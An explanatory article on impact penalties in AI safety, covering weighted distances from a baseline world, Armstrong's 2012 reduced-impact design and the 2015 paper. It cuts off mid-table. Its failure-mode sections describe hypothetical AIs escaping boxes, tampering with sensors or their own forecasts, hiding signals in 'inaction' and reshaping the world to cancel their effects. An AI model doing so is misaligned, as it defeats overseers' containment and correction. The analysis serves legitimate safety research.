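# Impact measures in AI safety: penalising an agent's weighted distance from a baseline world, and how this fails

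## What an impact penalty is

An impact penalty is a quantity that designers subtract from an AI system's task score. The more the system changes the world, the larger the penalty. It is also called an impact measure or impact regulariser. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. The penalty is meant to make the system do its task and otherwise leave things roughly as they would have been. In this literature, an agent is any system that picks actions to score well on an objective, whether a program steering a figure around a small grid or a hypothetical machine far more capable than people.

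### What a task leaves out

Such a penalty is needed because task descriptions leave out most of the side effects an agent should avoid. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) consider three goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak system will probably pursue them in the ways people intend. A very powerful one could seize the Earth's resources to mass-produce paperclips, shut down the internet to stop the spam, or kill the patient to destroy the cancer cells.

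*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem on a much smaller scale. A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no value to the rest, so an agent that maximises it may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

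*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that a person's real utility can end up arbitrarily low if a robot keeps increasing the attributes its objective counts while the uncounted ones fall. The proof assumes that total resources are limited and that further increases in the counted attributes are worth less and less relative to the resources they use. One remedy in the paper is to let the robot keep the uncounted attributes at their current levels, which is similar to an impact penalty.

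A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect, because the agent can walk around the vase but can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

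Amodei and colleagues doubt that it is feasible to forbid the damage item by item, because there are many kinds of "vase". The robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls. The list of prohibitions gets longer as the agent grows more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein start with "don't kill anyone", then find that they must also prohibit imprisoning people, and then reducing their happiness or perceived liberty. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reference page *low impact* adds that such a blacklist is vulnerable whenever the AI gains the ability to affect something that nobody thought to include. Deciding which effects are "bad" or "important" also depends on the full detail of human values. Impact penalties rest on the hope that "change less" has a simpler core than "change nothing that matters".

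Amodei and colleagues give two further reasons for a general penalty. First, side effects are similar across tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so one good penalty might serve many agents. Second, the present state of the world may already reflect human preferences, which makes a disruption more likely to be bad than good. The second reason holds only on average. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that an agent that found a way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its other work, without drawbacks, should use it, but an impact penalty would discourage this.

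### The task score and the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form in one line:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the penalty, and μ is the penalty coefficient, which sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task score. The agent chooses the plan with the highest expected U. Later papers use β or λ for μ, and some apply the penalty at every time step, as Krakovna and colleagues do. A penalty is deliberately softer than a prohibition. An absolute rule against making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette however large the reward for it. With a penalty of the right size, the agent still breaks eggs to earn the reward for an omelette, but it doesn't walk through the vase to save a few seconds.

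For this to work, u must be bounded, meaning that it has a maximum. Suppose instead that the score rises by one for every paperclip, without limit. Turning a continent into factories carries a large penalty, but unless the penalty grows at least as fast as the output, the score from some number of paperclips will exceed it, and the agent then does best by making that many. The 2012 post *the mathematics of reduced impact*, where Armstrong first sketched the approach, avoids this with a paperclip maker whose score stops rising at 1,000 paperclips. Doing nothing gives that agent no score and no penalty, so any plan for which μR exceeds 1,000 is worse than doing nothing, whatever it produces. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the agent should be able to get close to the maximum without much difficulty. Otherwise it can always raise its score a little by having a little more impact.

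The penalty R has no upper bound, so that more impact always means a larger penalty. But *low impact* describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with that penalty would have put all its effort into reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties and never started its task. So as scenarios become less likely, the penalty must not grow faster than their probability shrinks.

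The coefficient μ sets how strict the penalty is. Lindner and colleagues note that if μ is too small, the side effects remain, and if it is too large, the agent cannot have even the effects its task needs. In general, μ also converts units, since the task score may be in paperclips and the penalty in something else. Lindner and colleagues add that a given μ corresponds to some cap on impact. An agent that weighs its score against the penalty using that μ ends up with the same plan as one that maximises its score under the cap.

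### Baseline, variables and deviation measure

The difficulty lies in defining the penalty R, which Krakovna and colleagues split into two choices that designers can make separately. The baseline is the state or world with which the agent's actual world is compared, and the deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the two into a number. If the comparison uses a list of variables, designers must also choose the list.

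Three baselines recur in the literature:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent never acted, or never been switched on.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent skipped only its latest action.

The starting-state baseline is the simplest, but Amodei and colleagues immediately saw that an agent penalised for every difference from the starting state will resist all change, including changes caused by the weather or other people. The two inaction baselines exclude from the penalty whatever would have happened anyway. Experiments from 2018 on tested how the three baselines behave in practice.

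The meaning of "doing nothing" is not always clear. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive, and Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction would likely cause a crash. A world where the agent never acted is also not quite the same as one where it was never switched on, because a machine's mere presence can change what people around it do. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world where the agent was never switched on. Krakovna and colleagues use the one where it never acted, with a special null action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

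The penalty uses a list of variables because comparing complete worlds is useless. Any action rearranges atoms, and those atoms disturb others, so two complete worlds never match. Coarse-graining avoids this problem by treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen list of variables. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the list as a set of functions, each of which takes the state of the world and returns one number. The choice of functions affects what counts as a change. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is constant if described as "the fan is on" but constantly changing if described by the position of each blade.

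The last part of an impact penalty is the deviation measure. The older and simpler approach adds up the differences in the variables themselves. Another family of measures is based on what the agent could still do from its current state. Relative reachability measures how much the agent has reduced the ability to reach other states, and attainable utility measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

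### The weighted sum

Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, describes the plain approach in words. The designer lists a huge number of variables (his examples are stock prices, air pressure and the odds of films winning Oscars), gives each one a weight, and takes the weighted sum of the deviations as the distance from the baseline. A weight is the number that says how much a change in one variable counts. In symbols, and with one addition to his description, the weighted-variable distance is:

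R = Σᵢ wᵢ × |xᵢ(actual) − xᵢ(baseline)| / sᵢ

The xᵢ are the variables and the wᵢ are their weights. The added divisor sᵢ is the variable's ordinary variation, for instance its standard deviation from one day to the next. Dividing by sᵢ expresses each difference as a multiple of that variation. Without a divisor like this, the sum would add pounds to decibels, and quoting a price in pence instead of pounds would make its term a hundred times larger.

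Suppose a town asks an agent to reduce its traffic jams, and each plan gets a task score from 0 to 100. One plan, which sends lorries down Mill Lane at night, scores 80. The designers compare three variables under this plan with the inaction baseline. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Variable | Baseline | Actual | Ordinary variation | Weight | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
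| Price of a loaf | £2.00 | £2.10 | £0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Night noise in Mill Lane | 45 dB | 54 dB | 3 dB | 2 | 6 |
| Pupils late for school | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The sum is R = 14. With μ = 2 the plan is worth U = 80 − 28 = 52.

A second plan only retimes the traffic lights. It scores 65 on the task, does not change the price of bread, raises the noise to 46.5 dB and reduces the number of late pupils to 16. Its penalty is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, so U = 65 − 8 = 57, and the agent retimes the lights. This choice depends on μ. If μ is below 1.5, the agent chooses the lorries instead. If μ is above 16.25, both plans are worth less than zero and the agent does nothing.

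The result depends just as much on the weights. If μ stays at 2 but the weight on noise falls from 2 to 0.5, the lorry plan is worth 61 and the lights plan 58.5. The only change is that someone has decided the sleep of people in Mill Lane counts for less.

The vertical bars in the formula discard the sign of the difference, so the sum penalises improvement and damage equally. In the bottom row of the table, fewer pupils are late, which is presumably one of the reasons the town wanted the jams gone, but this change adds 6 to the agent's penalty. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a truncated difference that counts losses and ignores gains, but they apply it to quantities that already measure value. To apply it to loaf prices and decibels, someone would first have to say which direction is the loss.

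Nobody can measure the baseline column, because the world in which the agent did nothing does not exist. The agent has to estimate it, and while it is still choosing between plans, it has to estimate the "actual" column too. Naiff and Goel therefore treat the agent's model of the world as a separate component of the problem, alongside the baseline and the measure of impact.

A sum is also only one way to combine the terms. Naiff and Goel give the example of a rule that takes only the largest difference. Applied to the weighted terms in the table, it would give the lorry plan a penalty of 6 instead of 14. The agent could then add any number of disturbances without raising the penalty, provided none was larger than the largest already there. Under the weighted sum, every disturbance to a listed variable with a weight above zero adds to the penalty.

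### Two open questions

Two questions have shaped the history of the idea, and the first is who sets the weights. A town meeting can debate three weights but not millions, and leaving the weights out is also a choice. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose agent is penalised for the total mass of its waste, whatever the waste contains. The agent may then choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste, and no value of μ fixes this. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind said that an impact measure both useful and free of human values is probably not possible, and that preferences could enter through the weights or through the choice of what to represent. She was unsure whether this is any easier than teaching a system human values outright, but thought a separate penalty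 term might be easier for people to interpret.

The second question is what the agent will do to make the sum small. In the lorry plan, holding up the school bus until eight more pupils are late takes 6 off R and adds 12 to U, without lowering the traffic score. One respondent to the 2012 post warned that an AI minimising a huge penalty over the world would exert a great deal of power to do so. Armstrong later described the extreme case of an AI that takes control of everyone's brains because that is the easiest way to bring the other variables back to their baseline values.

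## 2012: comparing millions of measurements with a world without the AI

*The mathematics of reduced impact* starts from the idea that if nothing limits a very capable machine, its goal is the most important fact anyone can know about the future. If an AI is about to tile the universe with little smiley faces, it hardly matters who becomes the next US president. Armstrong reasoned that, conversely, if an AI has little impact, its goal should not matter much, and a world where nobody built it should look much like the world where somebody did.

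He posted the idea on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and asked readers for mathematical tools to turn it into a number an AI could compute. He hoped that a reduced-impact AI would give people time to correct errors and improve their security, and perhaps help them build a better AI later. Commenters raised most of the objections that later work had to answer.

### A master, a disciple and a chance event

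To compare the world with the AI to the world without it, the AI needs a precise definition of "without it". Armstrong's design uses two AIs. The master's only action is to write the source code S of a second AI, the disciple, which then does the work. The code travels down a wire. It arrives intact if a chance event sets X = 1, which should be very likely, and nothing arrives if X = 0. The question "what if nobody had created the disciple?" then becomes "what if X had been 0?", which is about an ordinary physical event.

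X has to be determined purely by chance. In an example from the thread, a politician has promised to set X to 1. The AI might conclude that X = 0 is more likely in a world where the politician has a brain tumour, so its comparison would include the effects of the tumour as well as those of the missing disciple. One commenter added that anyone who knew X, or could persuade the AI that they might know it, could blackmail the AI. Armstrong also admitted that the master must have a sound picture of the world and be able to find X in it, but he thought this was much simpler than the problems with other ways of defining a counterfactual.

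Armstrong's example is the paperclip maker whose score stops rising at 1,000 clips. Its disciple wanders around an open factory with no other safeguards. For each piece of code the master considers, it makes two forecasts from its evidence e, everything it has observed so far. P(e,S,1) is its probability distribution over future worlds if the code gets through, and P(e,S,0) is the distribution if the code is lost. Armstrong treats the world with the lost code as safe, so the penalty should measure the distance between the two forecasts.

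### Sorting worlds by their measurements

Adding up the absolute differences between each possible world's two probabilities fails to measure the disciple's impact. Worlds with a working disciple have almost no chance of occurring if X = 0, and worlds without one have almost no chance if X = 1. Since the probabilities in each forecast add up to 1, the differences add up to about 2 for any disciple that does anything, whether it bends one paperclip or dismantles a planet.

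Armstrong's remedy is coarse-graining, with a huge list of measurements that sorts similar worlds into one category W. His suggestions include the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses, the pesticides used on strawberries and the number of lolcats (captioned cat pictures) that people view each minute. He called the method "twenty (million) questions". With categories in place of exact worlds, and a sum in place of his integral, the penalty is:

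R = Σ_W |P(e,S,1)(W) − P(e,S,0)(W)|

Suppose, for example, that there are only two measurements, pesticide use and circus ticket prices, and each has two possible values. The master considers a modest disciple that works inside the factory and a greedy one that turns farmland into paperclip plants.

| Pesticide use | Circus tickets | Code lost (X = 0) | Modest disciple | Greedy disciple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
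| Normal | Normal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Normal | Dearer | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed | Normal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Collapsed | Dearer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The modest disciple's penalty is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The greedy disciple's is 0.85 + 0.05 + 0.11 + 0.79 = 1.80, close to the maximum of 2. If both would make the full 1,000 clips and μ is 600, the modest code is worth 1,000 − 12 = 988 and the greedy code is worth 1,000 − 1,080 = −80, so the master writes the modest code.

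This measure compares the probabilities of whole categories and, unlike the later weighted-variable distance, gives no variable a weight of its own. A reply defending the proposal explains why that might be an advantage. If two worlds match on the Dow Jones, air pressure and London's sewage but differ in the amount of metal in the upper atmosphere, they should count as no more alike than two worlds that differ on everything. Similarly, a guard who hears that every camera is clear except camera 5, which has stopped working, should not conclude that all is well. In a weighted sum, one alarming variable can add little to a total that includes millions of variables with normal values.

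Sorting worlds into categories still involves a choice of weights. Somebody has to decide how much more expensive a circus ticket must be before the world moves into another category, and finer categories make smaller changes count. Armstrong saw that the categories could wrongly group worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that people would consider the same.

### Estimating first and subtracting afterwards

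Armstrong specifies that the AI first estimates the probability of a category with the disciple, then estimates it without the disciple, and only then takes the difference. It must not try to estimate directly how different the two worlds will be.

The reason is that tiny differences grow into large ones in a chaotic system. A butterfly's wingbeat may decide whether a hurricane forms on the other side of the world a year later. Suppose that one hurricane will hit one of ten coasts, and that the AI has no idea which. Its forecast is 10% for each coast whether X = 1 or X = 0, so the difference is zero. Suppose the AI instead estimates how far apart the actual outcomes will be. The disciple's movements will have stirred the air, so the hurricane probably hits a different coast. If the two landfalls are independent, they are on different coasts nine times in ten, and each time the difference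 is 2. The expected difference is therefore 1.8, the same as the greedy disciple scored for ruining the farms.

A commenter suggested testing the idea in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. An AI could control a five-by-five region, and a computer could run the game with and without the AI and count the squares that end up different. Others replied that a raw count is not very informative when small changes spread chaotically. They added that although the game involves no chance, an AI would still have to work with probabilities unless it had unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the board.

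### What the measurements can miss

Armstrong admitted that the list was not foolproof. In theory, the disciple could take over the cosmos while leaving GDP and lolcat views almost unchanged. He thought it more plausible that the disciple would leave unchanged whatever instruments report these figures to the AI. He proposed adding more measurements, taken in more varied ways, until the master judged that the few extra points of a bounded score were not worth the risk.

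Commenters objected that the concentration of iron in the atmosphere, a sensor's reading of it and the AI's own estimate of it are three different things, and that an AI can tamper with a sensor. One commenter argued that if designers could make an AI care about the iron itself, they would already have done much of the work of making it care about what people want. The reply was that iron is far easier to define than love. That seems right for iron, but the proposal also used GDP and circus tickets, which are not defined in physics.

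A defender and a critic of the proposal also disagreed about how much protection a long list of constraints gives. The defender was certain he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but would not know where to begin with a few million constraints covering nature, industry and the internet. The critic quoted the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's distinction between software so simple that it obviously has no faults and software so complicated that it has no obvious faults. He guessed that an opponent three standard deviations more intelligent than the people who wrote the constraints would have about a 1% chance of beating them on each attempt. At a few days per attempt, he expected it to succeed within a year. His reasoning applies to any fixed list, because an AI can keep searching for a gap after its designers have stopped.

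Besides the list of measurements, Armstrong's post sketches other comparisons, including whether the two forecasts have the same general shape and whether learning X changes which facts about the world are important. The name of the next US president normally matters more than the possibility that some complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind, but for an AI about to seize power, the order is presumably reversed. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, from February 2013, Armstrong called an approach of this kind, based on the information in the AI's evidence, the most promising. The list of measurements nevertheless drew most of the criticism, and the weighted sum developed from it.

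### Yudkowsky's objection and the option of doing nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the proposal was fundamentally on the wrong track. He predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would deploy nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) across the world to cancel its own butterfly effects and force events onto the path they would have taken without it. He wrote that weighting the grains by importance would not help. A smaller weight on a variable reduces what the AI gains by pushing that variable back, but the AI still gains something unless the weight is zero, which leaves the variable unprotected.

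Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong thanks for help at the top of *the mathematics of reduced impact*, was also pessimistic about the general approach, but he disagreed with this argument against it. The AI can always do nothing and receive no penalty. So if its task score runs from 0 to 1, it will never choose a plan whose expected penalty, with μ included, is above 1, as with the paperclip maker's limit of 1,000. Designers need a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for massive nanotechnology, but is lower than the task score for some useful plan. Christiano thought this was not so hard, given a set of measurements on which the AI ought to have very little effect.

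X ensures that doing nothing carries no penalty, provided that people destroy all traces of the AI's reasoning. The commenter wedrifid doubted this, arguing that an AI that switches itself off disappoints its makers, who then build another prototype with different restrictions, and that this could change the world more than most answers the AI might have given. But if the AI outputs nothing, people see exactly what they would have seen had chance erased its output. The two forecasts are therefore identical and R is zero, whatever people do next.

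Christiano's argument therefore refutes the claim that a huge penalty must by itself make the AI exert huge power, but it leaves open whether the nanotechnology would be penalised at all. The machines in Yudkowsky's scenario exist to bring the measurements back to their baseline values, so if the penalty depended only on the final values, the penalty for using them could be very small. One defender of the proposal conceded this in a reply, for the case where no measurement detects the nanotechnology and the penalty averages the deviations. He or she suggested penalising the largest deviation at any moment instead. The AI's initial seizure of the world would then count in full, however it rearranged things afterwards.

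Another commenter pointed out that in a hundred million years the world will look very different just because people used the AI for something, so the largest deviation will be enormous whatever the AI does. He proposed discounting later differences, which would protect the distant future less than the near future.

Christiano's argument also depends on when the AI chooses. Before it has acted, doing nothing incurs no penalty. Once one of its acts has had a large unforeseen effect, the AI is penalised for that effect even if it never acts again, so it can reduce the penalty by cancelling the effect. Someone in the thread asked why an AI would use massive resources to restore the old course of history when it could turn itself off. The answer was that an AI minimising the net difference is allowed to exert further influence whenever that influence undoes an earlier change. Armstrong's master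 avoids this problem because it acts only once, but an AI that went on choosing under the same penalty would not. In 2017 Armstrong used equations to show when such an AI would prefer the drastic plan.

### The sneeze, the hurricane and Florida

Yudkowsky gave an example of the unforeseen effect. Someone asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whether a certain computer program will ever finish running. The oracle answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, escapes its confinement and carefully destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

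Christiano answered that the sneeze may well have prevented the hurricane, but nobody could have known that it would. He suggested thinking of a hurricane as the XOR, or "exclusive or", of a million small events, so that it forms only if an odd number of them happen. The sneeze is one of the events, so adding or removing it always reverses the outcome. But if even one of the others is a fair coin toss that the AI cannot foresee, the forecast is 50% with or without the sneeze, and the penalty does not change.

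If the events are independent and the i-th has probability pᵢ, then adding the sneeze shifts the forecast by the product of |1 − 2pᵢ| over all the other events. One fair coin makes the product zero. Even if the AI is 99% sure how each of 999 other events will turn out, the product is 0.98⁹⁹⁹, which is less than two in a billion.

Wedrifid objected that the sneeze becomes informative as soon as the AI has any information about each of the other events, even if that information is far from perfect. Christiano replied that the effect shrinks exponentially with the number of events the AI is unsure of, and that 2 to the power of minus a billion is zero for practical purposes. The formula supports both points, since the product is above zero whenever none of the probabilities is exactly one half, but is still far too small to matter.

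The argument is harder to make if the universe contains no real chance, because a perfect calculator could then predict the hurricane. For this case Christiano appealed to Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem about the limits of computation. Viola (2026), in *Revisiting the XOR lemma*, gives it roughly as follows. Suppose that circuits of a given size can match the answers to some yes-or-no problem with a correlation of at most ε, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is always right. Then circuits of nearly that size can match the XOR of k independent copies of the problem with a correlation of only about ε to the power k. If ε is 0.1 and there are ten copies, that is one in ten billion. So an AI with limited computing power can be as unable to predict a fixed future as a random one. This is an analogy rather than a proof, because weather is not a set of independent copies of one problem. Christiano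 said that he could weaken the XOR assumption, and that the hurricane only needed to be sensitive to many different inputs.

Wedrifid mainly objected that the "background probability" of a hurricane only reflects somebody's ignorance, because physics determines what happens. This is true, but it doesn't damage the proposal, because Armstrong based the penalty on the AI's forecasts, which express partial ignorance. Christiano had the stronger argument about unforeseeable effects, because an AI that cannot tell which way its sneeze will push the weather has no predicted effect to cancel.

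Yudkowsky raised a subtler problem with the option of doing nothing. Even an idle computer gives off electromagnetic radiation and shows its output at a particular moment. If the designers classify all of this as "doing nothing", an AI avoiding a huge penalty will stay within that class and use the radiation and the timing to pursue its other goals. Christiano answered that shuffling electrons does not noticeably change the AI's forecasts. This answer covers accidental noise but not a signal that the AI sends on purpose, because the designers exempted the timing from the penalty when they classified it as inaction.

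### An effect the AI can foresee

Wedrifid then proposed an example that doesn't involve weather. Someone again asks the oracle whether a Turing machine halts, but this machine halts only if a certain theorem is true. The oracle finds that it does halt. The researchers don't yet know that the proof will lead to a new understanding of a detail of applied physics, and from there to a new way of producing energy. From what it knows of psychology and economics, the oracle expects one of three futures, all very different from a world without its answer. It expects refusing to answer to be even worse, because that would reveal how important the answer is. The oracle must change as little as possible, and Wedrifid ends the example with "BOOM!"

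Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid. In his own version, a researcher would read the oracle's answer and predictably leave their partner, and the oracle would then go to extreme lengths to reunite the couple. His general point was that a single predictable butterfly effect is enough to cause this kind of failure. Christiano's XOR argument covers effects that remain indistinguishable from noise, but nothing guarantees that every important effect will remain so.

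The example is wrong in one detail, because the oracle doesn't need to blow anything up. Under Armstrong's definition a refusal looks the same as an erased answer, so the oracle can refuse without penalty, and with a strict enough penalty it would say nothing. But that silence makes it useless for exactly the questions whose answers matter. The defence of the list in the thread accepts the same result for the Dow Jones. If the company that built the AI is about to go public and will publish the test results just beforehand, the AI can foresee an effect on share prices, so it outputs nothing.

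The same defender also looked for measurements that would allow small effects and still catch large ones. These should be too chaotic for the AI to predict how a minor act would change them, yet somewhat predictable when the change is large. Perhaps the volatility of the Dow Jones would work, but not its level. The defender worried most that there might be too few such measurements to cover all the ways an AI could misbehave. Even if there were enough, a wanted effect can be as large and predictable as an unwanted one, as a cure for cancer certainly would be.

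The news that somebody has built a working reduced-impact AI is a large, foreseeable effect. A commenter imagined a paperclip maker that orders its clips by post and shuts down, so that people learn as little as possible from it. If people had already learned something important, the AI would have to stop them from using that knowledge, and they would fight back. Armstrong had set the problem aside at the start, and in the comments he offered what he called a poor solution. The disciple would work in a hidden box surrounded by chaotic processes, with a very small chance that another event would destroy the box and its contents within the hour. The master would plan as though the destruction were certain. Another commenter asked what useful result would be left after everything had been incinerated.

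### One hour outside a sealed box

Christiano thought a narrower comparison entirely avoided the problem in wedrifid's example. The AI sits in a well-insulated box, and the penalty counts only its effects outside the box during the next hour. It writes its answer into a small piece of memory. After thirty minutes the operators destroy everything else in the box, and when the hour is up they remove the memory and read it. The answer may then transform the energy industry or end a relationship, but the penalty doesn't cover effects after the hour, so the AI has no reason to prevent them.

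He listed the difficulties himself. He doubted that anyone could define an hour, or the inside of a box, in terms that would keep their meaning in an AI's model of the world. The AI might send out helpers that stay inactive for an hour before taking over the world, though it would be hard to do this without some predictable effect outside the box. The penalty also doesn't prevent a malicious answer, because it doesn't cover what people do after reading the answer.

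Yudkowsky asked whether this was anything more than an AI that cares about nothing beyond the next hour, can output only a limited number of bits, and gets blown up afterwards. As far as he could tell, none of the safety came from an impact measure. Christiano replied with the example of an AI asked to maximise the chance of a reward signal. Without the penalty, it might break out of the box and kill everyone to secure the reward. The penalty makes that unattractive, which Christiano described as a formal version of "stay in the box". He said he had argued for so long only to show that butterfly effects were not the problem people thought they were, and he was sceptical that Armstrong's more general aim could be achieved.

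The penalty for outside effects helps a little here, because it discourages an AI that cares only about the next hour from taking over supercomputers during that hour to improve its answer. Otherwise, Yudkowsky's question addressed the central issue. The one-hour version avoids the problem in wedrifid's example because it ignores nearly everything people would want an impact measure to detect. Christiano said that good physical containment would bring similar gains, but Armstrong wanted a disciple that could walk around an open factory.

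### When every act scores the maximum

Yudkowsky later added a different objection in *low impact*. If designers define impact as the number of things an AI affects, every act has the same, maximum impact, because even twitching a thumb will eventually disturb atoms on the far side of the galaxy. Subtracting the same penalty from every plan's score doesn't change how the plans rank, so the AI behaves as it would without the penalty.

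Armstrong turned to coarse-graining because every disciple that did anything scored about 2 on the impact measure, while doing nothing scored 0. If the penalty weight μ is large enough, the AI does nothing. If μ is any smaller, the AI does whatever gives the best task score, however destructive. No value of μ makes it prefer a careful plan to a careless one for changing less.

A penalty that measures amounts can reach its maximum too. If any act at all will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere, the AI incurs no extra penalty for rearranging it usefully, such as by raising a hurricane or directing lightning at a target. Estimating first and subtracting afterwards prevents this, because a deliberate lightning strike changes the forecast and an accidental stirring of the air does not. *low impact* mentions counting only foreseeable effects as a possible patch, but calls it worrying because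 it might allow the AI to release a poison as long as nobody knows who will be hurt.

In Armstrong's version, the answer depends on which measurements are on the list. If the list includes the number of poisonings, ten extra deaths change the forecast even though the AI cannot name the victims. But the comparison does not register an act that only changes who suffers a harm that was coming anyway, so an AI would receive no penalty for moving a hurricane from one unknown town to another.

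Yudkowsky also worried about when the penalty would stop working. A weak AI has a simple model of the world, in which most actions affect only a few things, so during training it may seem to keep its impact small as its designers intended. As it grows more capable, it may learn that everything it does affects everything else. The penalty would then stop influencing its choices, possibly after it had become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

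## 2015–2017: a formal definition of low impact

Armstrong developed the 2012 sketch into a paper, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, with Benjamin Levinstein, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The paper is dated 2015, but later work usually cites it as 2017, when Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* presented it as a write-up of ideas from the intervening years. Several of these ideas had first appeared in separate posts, where readers found some of the problems.

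### A signal that may not arrive

The paper keeps the wire and the chance event of 2012 but replaces the master and the disciple with a single AI. X is now the event that a signal gets through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, and turns the AI on. ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. Low impact means that the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

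The gas needs only a tiny chance of blocking the signal. A probability given ¬X describes the worlds where the signal fails, however rare they are, so the designers can make X almost certain and still have a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that if the signal did fail, people would probably doubt their estimate of the odds and try again, so a world with ¬X may soon contain a working AI. They mention possible remedies but don't give details.

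They also put the AI in a box, to hide whether it is on rather than to confine it. Any visible difference between X and ¬X then comes from the AI's decisions and not from people learning that it exists. Armstrong's 2013 post *Reduced impact AI* describes a room with enough tools for the AI to do whatever it likes. After an hour, the operators overwrite the AI's mind and shake the room vigorously, which allows the AI to behave as if it had never been turned on.

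### World vectors and cells

For each possible world w, the world vector V_w is the list of values that the chosen variables have in w. Two worlds with the same vector belong to the same cell. Armstrong and Levinstein's examples of variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Designers have to divide a continuous variable such as air pressure into ranges, since otherwise hardly any two worlds would match. The penalty is:

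R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The cells are the 2012 categories under a new name. But the penalty is now the largest difference between the two forecasts, whereas *the mathematics of reduced impact* added up all the differences. The paper does not explain the change, but it mentions that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

The number of questions has grown from twenty million in 2012 to twenty billion. Armstrong and Levinstein want enough variables, of enough different kinds, that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables (30 yes/no variables make more than a billion cells), and the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. They therefore expect each added variable to make it harder for the AI to find a destructive plan that the designers have missed. Their diagram shows a many-dimensional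 box that contains the world without the AI. The AI must stay within the box, and the designers hope that everything in it is safe.

The list must exclude variables that depend too directly on X, such as the AI's own electricity use. That use is almost certain given X and almost impossible given ¬X, so the AI would be penalised just for being on. The whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

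The variables do not need exact definitions. The designers could define the Shanghai closing numbers as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry noise or nothing, but its signal would still sort worlds into cells, which is all it has to do. This partly answers the 2012 objection that a quantity and a sensor's reading of it are different things. Armstrong and Levinstein accept readings in place of the quantities and rely on having billions of readings. Designers then don't have to explain to the AI what a stock exchange is, although it could still set the readings itself.

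### Only predictable effects count

Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day and serves apricots instead of biscuits. Partly for that reason, the voter chooses Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count this as high impact, because any number of trifles could have swung such a close election. They conclude, as Christiano had in the dispute over butterfly effects, that a penalty should cover only the changes that someone could predict from knowing X.

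The penalty therefore depends on how well the AI can forecast. An AI that knew the voter well enough to foresee the effect of the apricots would be penalised for serving them. Lindner and colleagues point out that agents with very good forecasts, for example from a powerful physics engine, will have the strongest incentive to do nothing. Designers can't solve this by giving the agent worse forecasts, because it needs good ones to avoid doing harm. Using broad variables doesn't fully solve it either, because small disturbances change even a broad variable like the weather. An advanced AI might also revise how it represents the world, and the designers would then no longer control how coarse the variables are.

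A second weakness is that the AI calculates R with its own forecasting module, which it might alter. An AI committed to low impact would arguably make sure its future versions are too, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not find this fully reassuring. For instance, if the programmers sloppily defined the forecast as "the output of that box over there", the AI could change its penalty by tampering with the box.

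### A longer list can make the penalty smaller

The formula has a more serious problem, which shows up in a calculation that is not in the paper. The calculation uses a list of n independent yes/no variables. Each has a 50% chance of being "yes" with the AI off and a 90% chance with it on, so the AI has shifted the probability of every variable on the list.

The cell in which every variable is "yes" has a probability of 0.5ⁿ without the AI and 0.9ⁿ with it. No other cell changes by more, so R = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. The table compares R with two other measures. Total variation is half the sum that Armstrong used in 2012, so it runs from 0 to 1. The sum of shifts adds up the change in each variable's probability of "yes", which is 0.4 for every variable.

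| Variables (n) | Largest cell difference (R) | Total variation | Sum of shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
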